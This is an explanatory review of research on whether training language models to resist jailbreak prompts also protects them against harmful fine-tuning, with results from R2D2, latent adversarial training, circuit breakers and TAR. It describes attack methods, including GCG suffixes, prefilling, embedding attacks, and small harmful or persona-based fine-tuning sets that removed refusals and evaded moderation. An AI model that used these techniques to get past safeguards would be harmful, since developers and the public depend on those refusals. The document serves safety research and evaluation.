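# Does Training a Language Model to Resist Jailbreak Prompts Protect It Against Harmful Fine-Tuning?

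## Attacks through the prompt and attacks through the weights

A large language model generates text using billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as building weapons or breaking into computer systems. Attackers can get around these refusals in two broad ways. They can leave the weights alone and find a jailbreak prompt, an input that gets the model to answer anyway. Or they can change the weights, usually by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

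Some developers and researchers produce jailbreak-hardened models by giving models extra training so that they keep refusing when given jailbreak prompts. Most of these methods were designed to resist hostile inputs, so whether they also help when an attacker changes the weights is a separate question.

### How safety training produces refusals

After initial training on large amounts of text, a language model continues whatever text it receives, harmful or harmless. Safety training then adjusts the model's weights, usually with a mixture of methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers, and training uses a reward based on human preferences to make better answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of better and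 worse answers, without a separate reward model.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that much of the effect of safety training is on the first few words of the answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta with public weights, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of their 330 harmful test instructions. The base version of the same model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When they forced its answers to start with a refusal phrase, that share fell to 2.1% with the most effective phrase. They also compared the two versions' predictions token by token along harmful answers and found that they differed most over the first few tokens and far less after that.

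The researchers attribute this to the training data. People do not normally write examples that begin to answer a harmful request and then refuse. In RLHF, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for what would have followed. Its ability to continue a harmful answer therefore stays largely intact. When the researchers supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied opening grew longer.

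### What each attack changes

A jailbreak prompt changes only the model's input. It may be a story or role-play that a person wrote, or a string of characters that an algorithm optimized. The weights stay the same, so the prompt does not change the model for later users.

Harmful fine-tuning changes the weights so that the model complies with harmful requests without a jailbreak prompt. Benign fine-tuning uses the same procedure on harmless data, for instance to make a customer-service assistant, and can unintentionally weaken refusals. In weight editing, the attacker computes a change to the weights directly instead of training the model, for example to remove the internal signal that refusal depends on. Attackers can also alter a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, without changing the stored weights. "Tampering" covers all these changes to weights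 and activations.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in small steps. For each training example, it measures the probability the model assigns to the target answer and calculates how to change each weight to raise that probability. A gradient step is one update to the weights, based on a group of examples called a batch. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset, so 1,000 examples in batches of 50 give 20 gradient steps per epoch.

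In symbols, let θ be the current weights and let each example consist of standing instructions sᵢ, a user message uᵢ and a target answer aᵢ. Fine-tuning looks for the change Δθ that minimizes

−Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where p is the probability that the adjusted model gives to the target answer. Nothing in the formula distinguishes a harmful target from a harmless one.

Full-parameter fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced an alternative, low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains only an addition to it, the product BA of two thin matrices. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while a LoRA addition of rank 4 has 98,304. Across the whole of GPT-3, LoRA can cut the number of trainable parameters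 by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed for training by a factor of three. It also lets people with modest hardware, including attackers, fine-tune fairly large models.

### Who can mount which attack

A person with ordinary chat access can only send prompts. The provider can filter those prompts and the model's responses, and can close the account.

Customers of a fine-tuning service have more ways to change a model's behavior than users who can only prompt it. They upload a dataset, the provider trains the model on it privately, and they can then use the resulting model without seeing its weights. The provider can still inspect the data, mix in safety examples and test the model before serving it. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users. Existing customers are due to lose the ability to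 start new training jobs on January 6, 2027.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can attack it through the prompt or through the weights. Some developers publish their weights for download, and weights could also be stolen or leaked. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that a developer who has released weights can no longer restrict access or filter inputs and outputs. Whoever holds the weights can fine-tune all of them, train a LoRA adapter, edit the weights to remove refusals, or steer the model's activations.

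Someone who runs a model on their own computer can also use every prompt attack. They can type any jailbreak prompt a chat user could, try as many as they like, and write the first words of the model's answer. Some prompt attacks are even easier with the weights, because the algorithms that optimize a prompt need the model's gradients. A developer who releases weights therefore has to worry about attacks through both the prompt and the weights, and an attacker can choose whichever is easier. If users have only chat access, they can attack only through prompts, so hardening the model against those prompts can be worthwhile even if it does nothing against fine-tuning.

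### Ten examples in 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made it widely known how fragile refusals are under fine-tuning, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a current commercial OpenAI model, through the company's fine-tuning service, and Llama-2-7B-Chat on their own machines. Their test set had 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that the developers' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

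Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% for under $0.20. OpenAI's checks on training data did not stop the job. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after five gradient steps on ten examples, and reached 80.0% with a hundred examples. The test instructions did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had lost their refusals in general, not just memorized a few answers.

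A second dataset, also of ten examples, contained no harmful content. It trained the models to adopt an obedient persona, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate reached 87.3%. None of the moderation tools the researchers tried, including GPT-4, flagged this data.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the models' safety, though to a lesser degree. After one epoch on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. On Dolly, a similar collection, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama-2's rate increased less, from below 1% to 16.1% on Alpaca and 12.1% on Dolly. To explain these increases, the paper suggests that the model may forget part of its safety training as it learns something new, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness.

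Countermeasures helped only partly. Mixing 100 safety examples into a set of 100 harmful ones reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above its rate before fine-tuning. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can require such a mixture, but a developer can't enforce it once the weights are published.

### Measuring harm, knowledge and ability

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under a given attack. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, put it on a common footing with 510 harmful behaviors, 400 of them in text only. For N test inputs xᵢ meant to elicit a behavior y,

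ASR = (1/N) Σᵢ c(f(xᵢ), y),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's output and c is a classifier that returns 1 if the output shows the behavior and 0 if it does not. Details of the set-up matter a good deal. With older ways of scoring, the length of the output that researchers let the model write could change the ASR by up to 30%. Attack success rates from different papers are therefore risky to compare, and the useful comparisons are between models that one team tested in the same way.

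An answer that avoids refusing may still be worthless to an attacker. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for a jailbreak that translated requests into Scots Gaelic, and got mostly vacuous or incoherent text. Their StrongREJECT score gives a refusal 0 and otherwise averages two ratings, each scaled from 0 to 1, for how specific and how convincing the answer is:

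score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

The StrongREJECT ranking of 17 jailbreak methods had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking by human graders. The correlation was −0.39 for a ranking based on a simple search for refusal phrases.

Both measures mix willingness with skill to some degree. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test of knowledge alone, with several thousand four-option questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Experts chose questions whose answers are closely related to dangerous knowledge but are not dangerous themselves. A score near 25%, the level expected from guessing, suggests that the model lacks the knowledge an attacker would need. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, since a model may know the facts but be unable to assemble them into a working plan. Models rarely refuse WMDP questions, so a model that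 refuses every harmful request can still score high.

Researchers also need to know whether the model still works. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from elementary to professional level. By 2024, leading models had similar scores near the top, and *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder version with 12,032 questions and up to ten options each. A model can still pick the right letter on a multiple-choice test when it no longer writes coherent paragraphs. MT-Bench, introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), can detect this problem because it has 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, and a language model grades the answers.

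### What would count as protection

Hardening protects against tampering if the same attack leaves a hardened model less harmful than an unhardened copy of the same base model. It also protects if the hardened model needs more gradient steps, examples or computing power to become equally harmful. Both comparisons require the unhardened copy. Llama-2 held up better than GPT-3.5 Turbo against fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, but the two models differ in so many ways that the gap can't be attributed to any one training method.

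Evaluations also need to check the model's general capability, both after hardening and after an attack. A low harmfulness score doesn't show that hardening worked if the model now produces only gibberish. An attacker also gains little from removing a model's refusals if the attack ruins its general capability. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts tampering as successful only when the model complies with more harmful requests and keeps most of its general capability. Its main comparison allows a loss of at most 10% on MMLU-Pro.

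Test results also depend on how strong the attack is. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that the worst behavior testers find with prompts is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. Fine-tuning tests have the same limit, because a model that resists a badly tuned attempt may not resist a better-tuned one.

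Low harmfulness before the attack meets neither test of protection, because it describes weights that the attacker is about to change. Qi, Panda and colleagues measured the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat during harmful fine-tuning. It rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Hardening might lower the starting rate, or keep it low under jailbreak prompts that defeat an ordinary model, but the rate could still rise just as fast during fine-tuning. If a hardened model starts at a StrongREJECT score of 0.02 and its unhardened copy at 0.20, and the same attack takes both to 0.80, then hardening made the original model safer for chat users but did not make the fine-tuned model any less harmful.

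## How models are trained to resist jailbreak prompts

Researchers harden a safety-trained model by training it further under conditions that resemble an attack. In some methods, such as R2D2, an algorithm searches for a prompt that currently defeats the model, and training then makes the model refuse that prompt. Other methods work on the model's activations. Latent adversarial training disturbs the activations during training, while representation rerouting and contrastive representation learning change the activations that harmful text produces. Researchers published these four methods between February 2024 and June 2025.

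### Adversarial training on prompts

Adversarial training comes from image recognition, where researchers trained classifiers on pictures that an algorithm had altered to cause mistakes. Its objective has two nested parts. The inner part looks for the attack that raises the model's loss the most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss under that attack:

min over θ of Σᵢ max over a of L(θ; a(xᵢ), yᵢ).

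Here θ is the model's weights, xᵢ is a harmful request, a(xᵢ) is the same request after an attack has altered it, and yᵢ is the answer the developer wants, such as a refusal. The loss L is high when the model gives that answer a low probability. There are too many possible prompts to find the worst one, so in practice the training uses prompts that a search algorithm can find.

Mazeika and colleagues describe adversarial training of language models as a way to restrict what a model can output, because a jailbreak prompt can be any text. Adversarial training of an image classifier instead teaches it to ignore small changes, since an attack on an image classifier usually makes a change too small for a person to notice.

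The same researchers introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) alongside their HarmBench test set. R2D2 trains a model against greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an algorithm that adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of a harmful request. GCG uses the model's gradients to find replacement tokens that should make the model more likely to begin its response by complying, tests several of them, keeps the best and repeats. This process is slow, taking about 20 minutes to generate one suffix for a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100, a data-center graphics processor. An earlier team had avoided this slow process by training on a fixed list of harmful prompts, which did not adapt as the model changed, and had reported negative results.

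R2D2 saves time by keeping a pool of 180 attack prompts throughout training. In each of 500 iterations, it draws eight prompts from the pool, improves them with a few GCG steps against the current weights, and then updates the weights. Every 50 iterations it resets a fifth of the pool, so that the prompts stay varied. For an attack prompt x with a harmful target opening t, the update uses two losses:

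L_away = −log(1 − p(t | x; θ))

L_toward = −log p(t_refusal | x; θ).

The "away" loss lowers the probability of the harmful opening, and the "toward" loss raises the probability of a fixed refusal. The total loss also includes an ordinary fine-tuning loss on harmless conversations, which helps keep the model useful. Training took 16 hours on eight A100s.

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the base version of Mistral 7B, a model with public weights, and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chat model other developers had built from the same base. GCG succeeded on 69.5% of HarmBench behaviors against Zephyr and 5.5% against the R2D2 model. For jailbreak prompts written by people, the rates were 66.0% and 13.6%. R2D2 helped much less against attacks unlike GCG. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request based on the target's replies, succeeded 58.8% of the time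 against Zephyr and 48.0% against the R2D2 model. For TAP, a tree-search relative of PAIR, the rates were 66.5% and 60.8%. The researchers concluded that training may need to include several different attacks to produce general robustness.

Part of the improvement is in refusing plain harmful requests, which contain no adversarial text. Zephyr's developers had not trained it to avoid harmful answers, and it complied with 83.0% of plain requests on HarmBench's 200 standard behaviors, compared with 1.0% for the R2D2 model. Comparing R2D2 with a model that had ordinary refusal training would have better isolated the effect of the GCG prompts.

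### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) attacks a model's internal activations during training instead of its input text. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer adds its results to a running set of numbers called the residual stream. LAT adds a disturbance to that stream partway through the stack and trains the model to behave well in spite of it. Earlier, untargeted versions used disturbances that pushed the model away from the right answer. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used targeted disturbances, which steer the model toward a particular harmful answer.

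Each training example has a harmful request x, a refusal c and a harmful answer r. The first layers of the model, f, turn the request into activations f(x), and the remaining layers, g, turn activations into predictions. The inner loop holds the weights still and looks for a disturbance δ that minimizes

L_attack = −log P(r | g(f(x) + δ)) − log(1 − P(c | g(f(x) + δ))),

subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε.

This makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. The bound ε limits the size of the disturbance, since an unlimited one could replace the activations altogether. The outer loop then keeps δ in place and updates the weights to minimize the same expression with the two answers swapped:

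L_defense = −log P(c | g(f(x) + δ)) − log(1 − P(r | g(f(x) + δ))).

The researchers also added a loss on harmless conversations, computed without the disturbance. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, they used ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a later Meta model, they penalized any difference between the new model's predictions and the original's, which better preserved the model's abilities. They disturbed four layers spread through the network, each with its own bound. They applied the disturbance only at the positions of the request because the attack and the defense train toward different answers.

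On Llama-3, the researchers compared the original model, a copy with extra refusal training, and a copy that also had LAT and a similar form of training on the input embeddings, the vectors that represent each input token. The success rate of GCG fell from 19.7% to 3.9% with refusal training alone and to 0.9% with the full combination. For prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the answer, the rate fell from 48.8% to 13.5% and 6.8%, respectively. Refusal training alone raised PAIR's success rate from 8.9% to 14.3%, while the full combination lowered it to 3.3%. The model's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

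So refusal training on new data accounts for most of the improvement against GCG and prefilling. The Llama-3 experiment had no copy trained with disturbed embeddings alone, so its results do not show how much LAT itself contributed. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an untargeted version of LAT gave much less protection against prefilling and GCG. They could still find prompts by hand that got harmful answers from the hardened model.

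LAT also needed far less computation than R2D2. On Llama-2, R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many passes through the model as refusal training, while refusal training combined with LAT needed nine times as many. The combination did as well as R2D2 or better on all but one measure. Refusal feature adversarial training, a related method, uses a fixed disturbance instead of searching for one. The disturbance removes the internal signal that refusal depends on.

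### Representation rerouting

R2D2 and LAT train a model to refuse. Representation rerouting (RR), better known as "circuit breakers", is meant to work even when the model has failed to refuse. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that ordinary safety training leaves intact the internal states that produce harmful answers, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still activate them. This fits the finding that safety training acts mostly on the first few words of an answer. RR changes the model's activations throughout a harmful text, so that a model that starts a harmful answer soon produces nonsense.

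The training uses a frozen copy of the original model and a trainable copy, and two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful material. The retain set contains harmless conversations, along with requests that sound dangerous but are not. Let h(x) be the original model's activations on a text x and h′(x) the trainable model's activations on the same text. For harmful text, the rerouting loss is

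L_reroute = ReLU(cos(h(x), h′(x))).

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the loss stops pushing once the new activations are at right angles to the old ones. For text in the retain set, the loss is the distance between old and new activations:

L_retain = ‖h(x) − h′(x)‖₂.

The weighting of the two losses shifts over training. At step t of T,

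L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_reroute + α(t/2T) · L_retain,

where α is a constant. The weight on rerouting starts at α and falls to α/2, while the weight on retention rises from zero to α/2. Training therefore starts by breaking up the harmful activations, and puts more and more weight on keeping the harmless ones as they were.

The researchers used LoRA instead of training the original weights directly, which they found more stable and better at preserving the model's abilities. They added LoRA adapters to every linear layer in layers 0 through 20 and measured the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one A100.

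RR is harder to apply to models that already refuse well, because harmful requests mostly trigger refusals instead of the activations that RR is meant to change. For Llama-3, the researchers therefore removed some of the harmful requests from the circuit breaker set but kept the harmful answers. This lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also added refusals to the retain set. Leaving out these refusals lowered the average further, to 0.6%, but also lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.0 to 7.7.

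Zou and colleagues tested the hardened models on HarmBench with plain requests and nine attacks that they had not used in training. They also tested R2D2 for comparison. The table gives attack success rates in percent for some of these tests.

| Attack | Mistral 7B Instruct | R2D2 | Mistral + RR | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3 + RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
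| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Optimized input embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Steered activations | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

R2D2, which was trained against GCG, resisted that attack better than RR did, but it did much worse on PAIR and prefilling. The comparison between these two hardened Mistral models is inexact because R2D2 started from the base model and RR from the chat version, but the gaps on PAIR and prefilling are large.

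RR reduced the models' general ability only slightly. MT-Bench scores fell from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama-3, while the R2D2 model scored 6.00. Mistral with RR refused 3.4% of 500 harmless requests from real users, compared with 2.0% for the original and 10.6% for R2D2. Refusals rose more for Llama-3, from 2.2% to 6.2%.

### Contrastive representation learning

The rerouting loss moves harmful activations away from their old direction but does not specify where they should go, so they could end up close to the activations for harmless text or scatter in many directions. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to specify where they should go. It uses contrastive learning, which trains a model to place similar items close together and dissimilar items far apart.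 A common form, the triplet loss, compares an item, called the anchor, with one item it should be near and one it should be far from.

Using h and h′ as before for old and new activations, let m′ be the average of the new activations over all the harmful texts in a batch. For a harmful text x_h and a harmless text x_b, the losses are

L_harmful = ReLU(d(h′(x_h), m′) − d(h′(x_h), h(x_h)) + k_h)

L_benign = ReLU(d(h(x_b), h′(x_b)) − d(h′(x_b), m′) + k_b).

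d is a measure of distance, and k_h and k_b are margins. The harmful loss reaches zero when the new activations are at least k_h closer to the harmful average than to their old position. The benign loss reaches zero when the activations for harmless text stay near their old position and well away from the harmful average. A further term penalizes changes in the model's predictions on harmless text. The researchers showed that the rerouting loss is a simplified special case of this objective.

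They also borrowed an idea from adversarial training. A safety-trained model mostly refuses plain harmful requests, so its activations on those requests reveal little about how it behaves when an attack succeeds. In one version of the method, they inserted a small trainable module at a random layer and trained it to make the model give harmful answers. About 30% of the harmful activations used in training came from the model under this attack. They retrained the module regularly as the model changed. Like RR, both versions used LoRA.

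A stronger variant of GCG succeeded on 52.5% of 80 HarmBench behaviors against the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 13.75% against the released circuit-breaker model and none against the contrastive model. With the added attack module, the rate was 3.75%, or three behaviors. MMLU scores stayed within half a point of the original. Simko and colleagues also applied the method to a Mistral model, which remained much easier to attack but resisted slightly better than the circuit-breaker version.

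For attacks using optimized embeddings, the measured success rate depended heavily on the grader. The HarmBench classifier counted attacks on the circuit-breaker model as successful for 90.2% of 41 behaviors, and attacks on the contrastive model with the attack module for 75.6%. With a classifier based on StrongREJECT, the rates were 29.3% and 4.9%. Simko and colleagues suggest that the HarmBench classifier tends to judge an answer by its opening, even if the rest is incoherent. Methods that make harmful answers incoherent would therefore look weaker under that classifier.

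### Why researchers expected protection against unseen attacks

Training on prompts covers the prompts that the search finds and others that resemble them, as R2D2's results on PAIR illustrate. An attacker can word the same request in many other ways, such as in another language, inside a story, or with a meaningless suffix. If all these prompts lead to the same harmful answer, the model plausibly passes through similar internal states while writing it. Zou and colleagues argued on this basis that a developer who changes those states would need to cover a well-defined set of harmful outputs rather than anticipate every input that might produce them.

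Sheshadri and colleagues disturbed activations for a related reason. A model's inner layers represent text more abstractly than the input does, so a single disturbance there can represent many different prompts. They hypothesized that LAT removes some of the internal mechanism behind harmful behavior, whereas ordinary fine-tuning only suppresses it. They said their results support this hypothesis but do not confirm it.

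Some measurements support the idea of shared states. When Zou and colleagues prefilled a harmful answer, the hardened Llama-3's activations diverged sharply from the original model's, starting at layer 10, before the model had generated any text. But when they disguised a key word in the text prefilled for Mistral, the change came only after the model had begun generating. Models trained on one category of harm resisted requests in that category well, but their resistance to other categories depended on how similar those were to the one they had trained on.

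Simko and colleagues tested the idea more directly by translating harmful texts into five languages and randomly changing their capitalization. For each text, they found the variant whose activations the hardening had moved least, and divided that movement by the movement for the unaltered text. A ratio of 1 would mean that hardening moved both equally. The circuit-breaker model averaged 0.63 for straight-line distance and 0.49 for angle, while the contrastive model with the attack module averaged 0.80 and 0.70. These results suggest that different versions of the same harmful text share much of their internal representation, though disguising a text could substantially weaken the effect of circuit breakers on it.

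The success rates from 2024 are now mostly out of date. Within weeks, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, used a modified embedding attack to reach 100% success against both released circuit-breaker models, where the original evaluation had found 15.7% and 9.6%. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites this result and a separate attack that gets past defenses of this type by making harmful activations look harmless. Many other kinds of defense have proved similarly vulnerable, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes adaptive attacks that fully or substantially broke 12 well-known ones.

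### The assumption that the weights stay fixed

All four methods train the weights θ based on how the model behaves with exactly those weights. None of their objectives includes the change Δθ that an attacker makes by fine-tuning. In R2D2 the attacker controls the prompt, and in LAT the attacker controls a bounded change to the activations. RR trains without an attacker. The contrastive method uses an attack module that acts on activations and is not part of the finished model.

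Training therefore does not reward protection that would survive more gradient steps. A developer who wanted that protection could simulate fine-tuning in the inner loop, as the later method TAR does.

LAT comes closest to an exception because fine-tuning, like the disturbances in LAT training, alters a model's activations. If a light fine-tuning attack shifted them in a similar way, a LAT model might keep refusing. But fine-tuning can change the activations in every layer at once, on both the request and the answer, and no bound ε limits the size of the change, so experiments are needed to show whether the protection carries over.

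The original papers did not run those experiments on their refusal models. Mazeika and colleagues considered attackers with full access to the weights, but these attackers used the weights only to construct better inputs. All 18 of their attack methods change the model's input.

Zou and colleagues used broader language, writing that circuit breakers reduce a model's "ability to produce harmful outputs", which a reader could easily take to include its ability after fine-tuning. They tested one kind of tampering, steering the activations while leaving the weights unchanged, and the hardened models resisted it well, as the table shows. They reported no tests of fine-tuning attacks. In their limitations section, they restricted their claims to attacks that try to extract harmful content in single-turn conversations, and did not say whether the attacker might alter the weights.

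Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned only the latent adversarial training (LAT) models from which they had tried to remove hazardous knowledge. They left further study of resistance to fine-tuning on a few examples for future work. Simko and colleagues tested their method against attacks that used prompts and embeddings. They cautioned that it might fail against other attacks, especially those on the model's representations, but did not mention fine-tuning among its limitations.

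Schwinn and Geisler said embedding attacks are an unrealistically strong test of proprietary models and are mostly relevant to models with public weights, which attackers can also fine-tune.

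## Circuit breakers and R2D2 after harmful fine-tuning: a 2024 comparison

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an R2D2 model and a circuit-breaker model on harmful data, a test the original papers had not reported. Their main aim was to test their own method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and the jailbreak-hardened models served as comparisons. The team had an interest in TAR doing well, but some of its members had also worked on the older methods. It included six of the circuit-breaker paper's ten authors and Mantas Mazeika, first author of the paper that introduced R2D2.

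### Five models and five attacks

One of the five models was the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with only Meta's refusal training. The RR model, which Zou and colleagues had released, and the TAR model both came from it. The R2D2 model came from Mistral 7B.

The remaining model, RepNoise, comes from *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024). That paper trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to make its activations on harmful text resemble random noise, with the aim of making harmful behavior harder to recover through fine-tuning. In that paper's tests, which used attack data similar to the data used for the defense, RepNoise's harmfulness score stayed at or below 0.13 after fine-tuning, while the undefended model's rose to between 0.47 and 0.74.

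Tamirisa and colleagues ran five attacks on every model. Each attack fine-tuned all the weights for ten epochs on 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions. TAR's training had not used this dataset. The attacks differed in batch size, in learning rate (which scales the size of each update) and in whether it rose gradually at the start.

Four attacks used batches of 32 examples and one used batches of 16. Ten epochs on 541 examples take about 170 gradient steps with batches of 32 and about 340 with batches of 16. Both totals are far more than the six steps that removed most of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals in the test by Qi, Panda and colleagues.

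The experiment therefore shows each model's score after a fairly long attack, but not how quickly the model reached it. If RR had lasted 50 steps and ordinary refusals five, both models could still have finished with similar scores. That delay would be some protection, although an attacker with 541 examples and enough hardware for full fine-tuning could probably run the extra steps.

The researchers measured harm before and after fine-tuning by averaging the attack success rates of several kinds of jailbreak prompts from HarmBench. The prompts were fixed, not adapted to each model by an algorithm, which made this test easier for the models than the ten that Zou and colleagues ran. The original Llama-3 had an attack success rate of 14.7% before fine-tuning, compared with an average of 38.1% across those ten tests, which included prefilling and attacks on embeddings and activations.

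The fixed prompts may also have favored RR, because Zou and colleagues had chosen its training settings using fixed HarmBench prompts from a separate validation set. Schwinn and Geisler wrote in July 2024 that other evaluators were already getting past circuit breakers with simple manual changes to how a request was written. A low starting rate in this experiment is therefore stronger evidence of resistance to known prompts than to prompts an attacker designs for the model.

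### Before and after fine-tuning

The table gives the results, with attack success rates in percent. The rates after fine-tuning are averages over the five attacks.

| Model | Derived from | MT-Bench before | ASR before | ASR after | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.1 | 14.7 | 72.5 | 57.8 |
| RR | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.0 | 1.4 | 84.8 | 83.4 |
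| R2D2 | Mistral 7B | 6.0 | 25.0 | 78.3 | 53.3 |
| RepNoise | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 6.2 | 18.8 | 74.5 | 55.7 |
| TAR | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.3 | 31.4 | 63.9 | 32.5 |

RR was the hardest model to jailbreak before fine-tuning and the easiest afterwards. R2D2 also lost most of its resistance, and more than three-quarters of the attacks on it succeeded after fine-tuning. TAR had the lowest attack success rate after fine-tuning, although it had started with the highest. Tamirisa and colleagues said they did not prioritize the starting rate, and suggested that future work could combine TAR with a safeguard such as RR.

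These averages probably understate what an attacker could achieve, because someone who tried all five attacks would keep the model that complied most often.

The researchers measured MT-Bench scores only before the attacks, so it is unclear how much general ability the fine-tuned models kept. The HarmBench classifier's results are only limited evidence that they kept it, because the classifier may score an answer based on its opening.

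### What the comparison can support

The study shows that harmful fine-tuning can undo R2D2's refusals, but not whether R2D2 made the model any harder to fine-tune, because it did not test the same attacks on a related model without R2D2 training, such as Zephyr 7B. It also cannot show whether RepNoise made fine-tuning harder, because it included no untreated copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat.

The underlying models differ enough that comparing their scores after the attacks would not isolate the effect of R2D2. Before any fine-tuning, the R2D2 model had a higher ASR than the original Llama-3, 25.0% against 14.7%, even though only R2D2 had been adversarially trained on jailbreak prompts. The R2D2 model had only supervised fine-tuning, as Zou and colleagues note, whereas Meta had already trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct extensively to refuse.

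RR and the original Llama-3 are the only pair in the table that isolates the effect of a jailbreak-hardening method, because they had the same weights until Zou and colleagues applied RR to one of them. Before fine-tuning, the RR model's ASR was 13.3 points lower than the original's. After the same five attacks, it was 12.3 points higher. RR therefore fails the first test of protection, which is whether the hardened model is less harmful than its unhardened copy after the same attack.

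It is less certain that RR made the outcome worse. The comparison uses only one released RR model, and the five attacks are not independent experiments because they all used the same 541 examples. Tamirisa and colleagues repeated each attack in their hazardous-knowledge tests three times with different random seeds, which control chance elements such as the order of the training examples, but they describe no repeats for the refusal models. The 12.3-point gap could shrink or disappear in another run. These results are harder to reconcile with a large benefit from RR.

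The table might also suggest a general rule that models which resist jailbreak prompts better are easier to fine-tune. One way to check is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models before and after the attacks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between a model's two ranks. RR moves from first to last and TAR from last to first, so each contributes a squared difference of 16. The other three models keep their ranks. With n = 5, this gives ρ = 1 − (6 × 32)/(5 × 24) = −0.6.

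A correlation of −0.6 is weak evidence with only five models. If the order after fine-tuning were random, a correlation at least this far from zero, in either direction, would occur 35% of the time. Removing either RR or TAR changes the correlation to −0.2. TAR also had a different purpose from the other methods. Its developers accepted a higher starting ASR in exchange for resistance to fine-tuning. The comparison shows one clear reversal, for RR, but gives little basis for a general rule.

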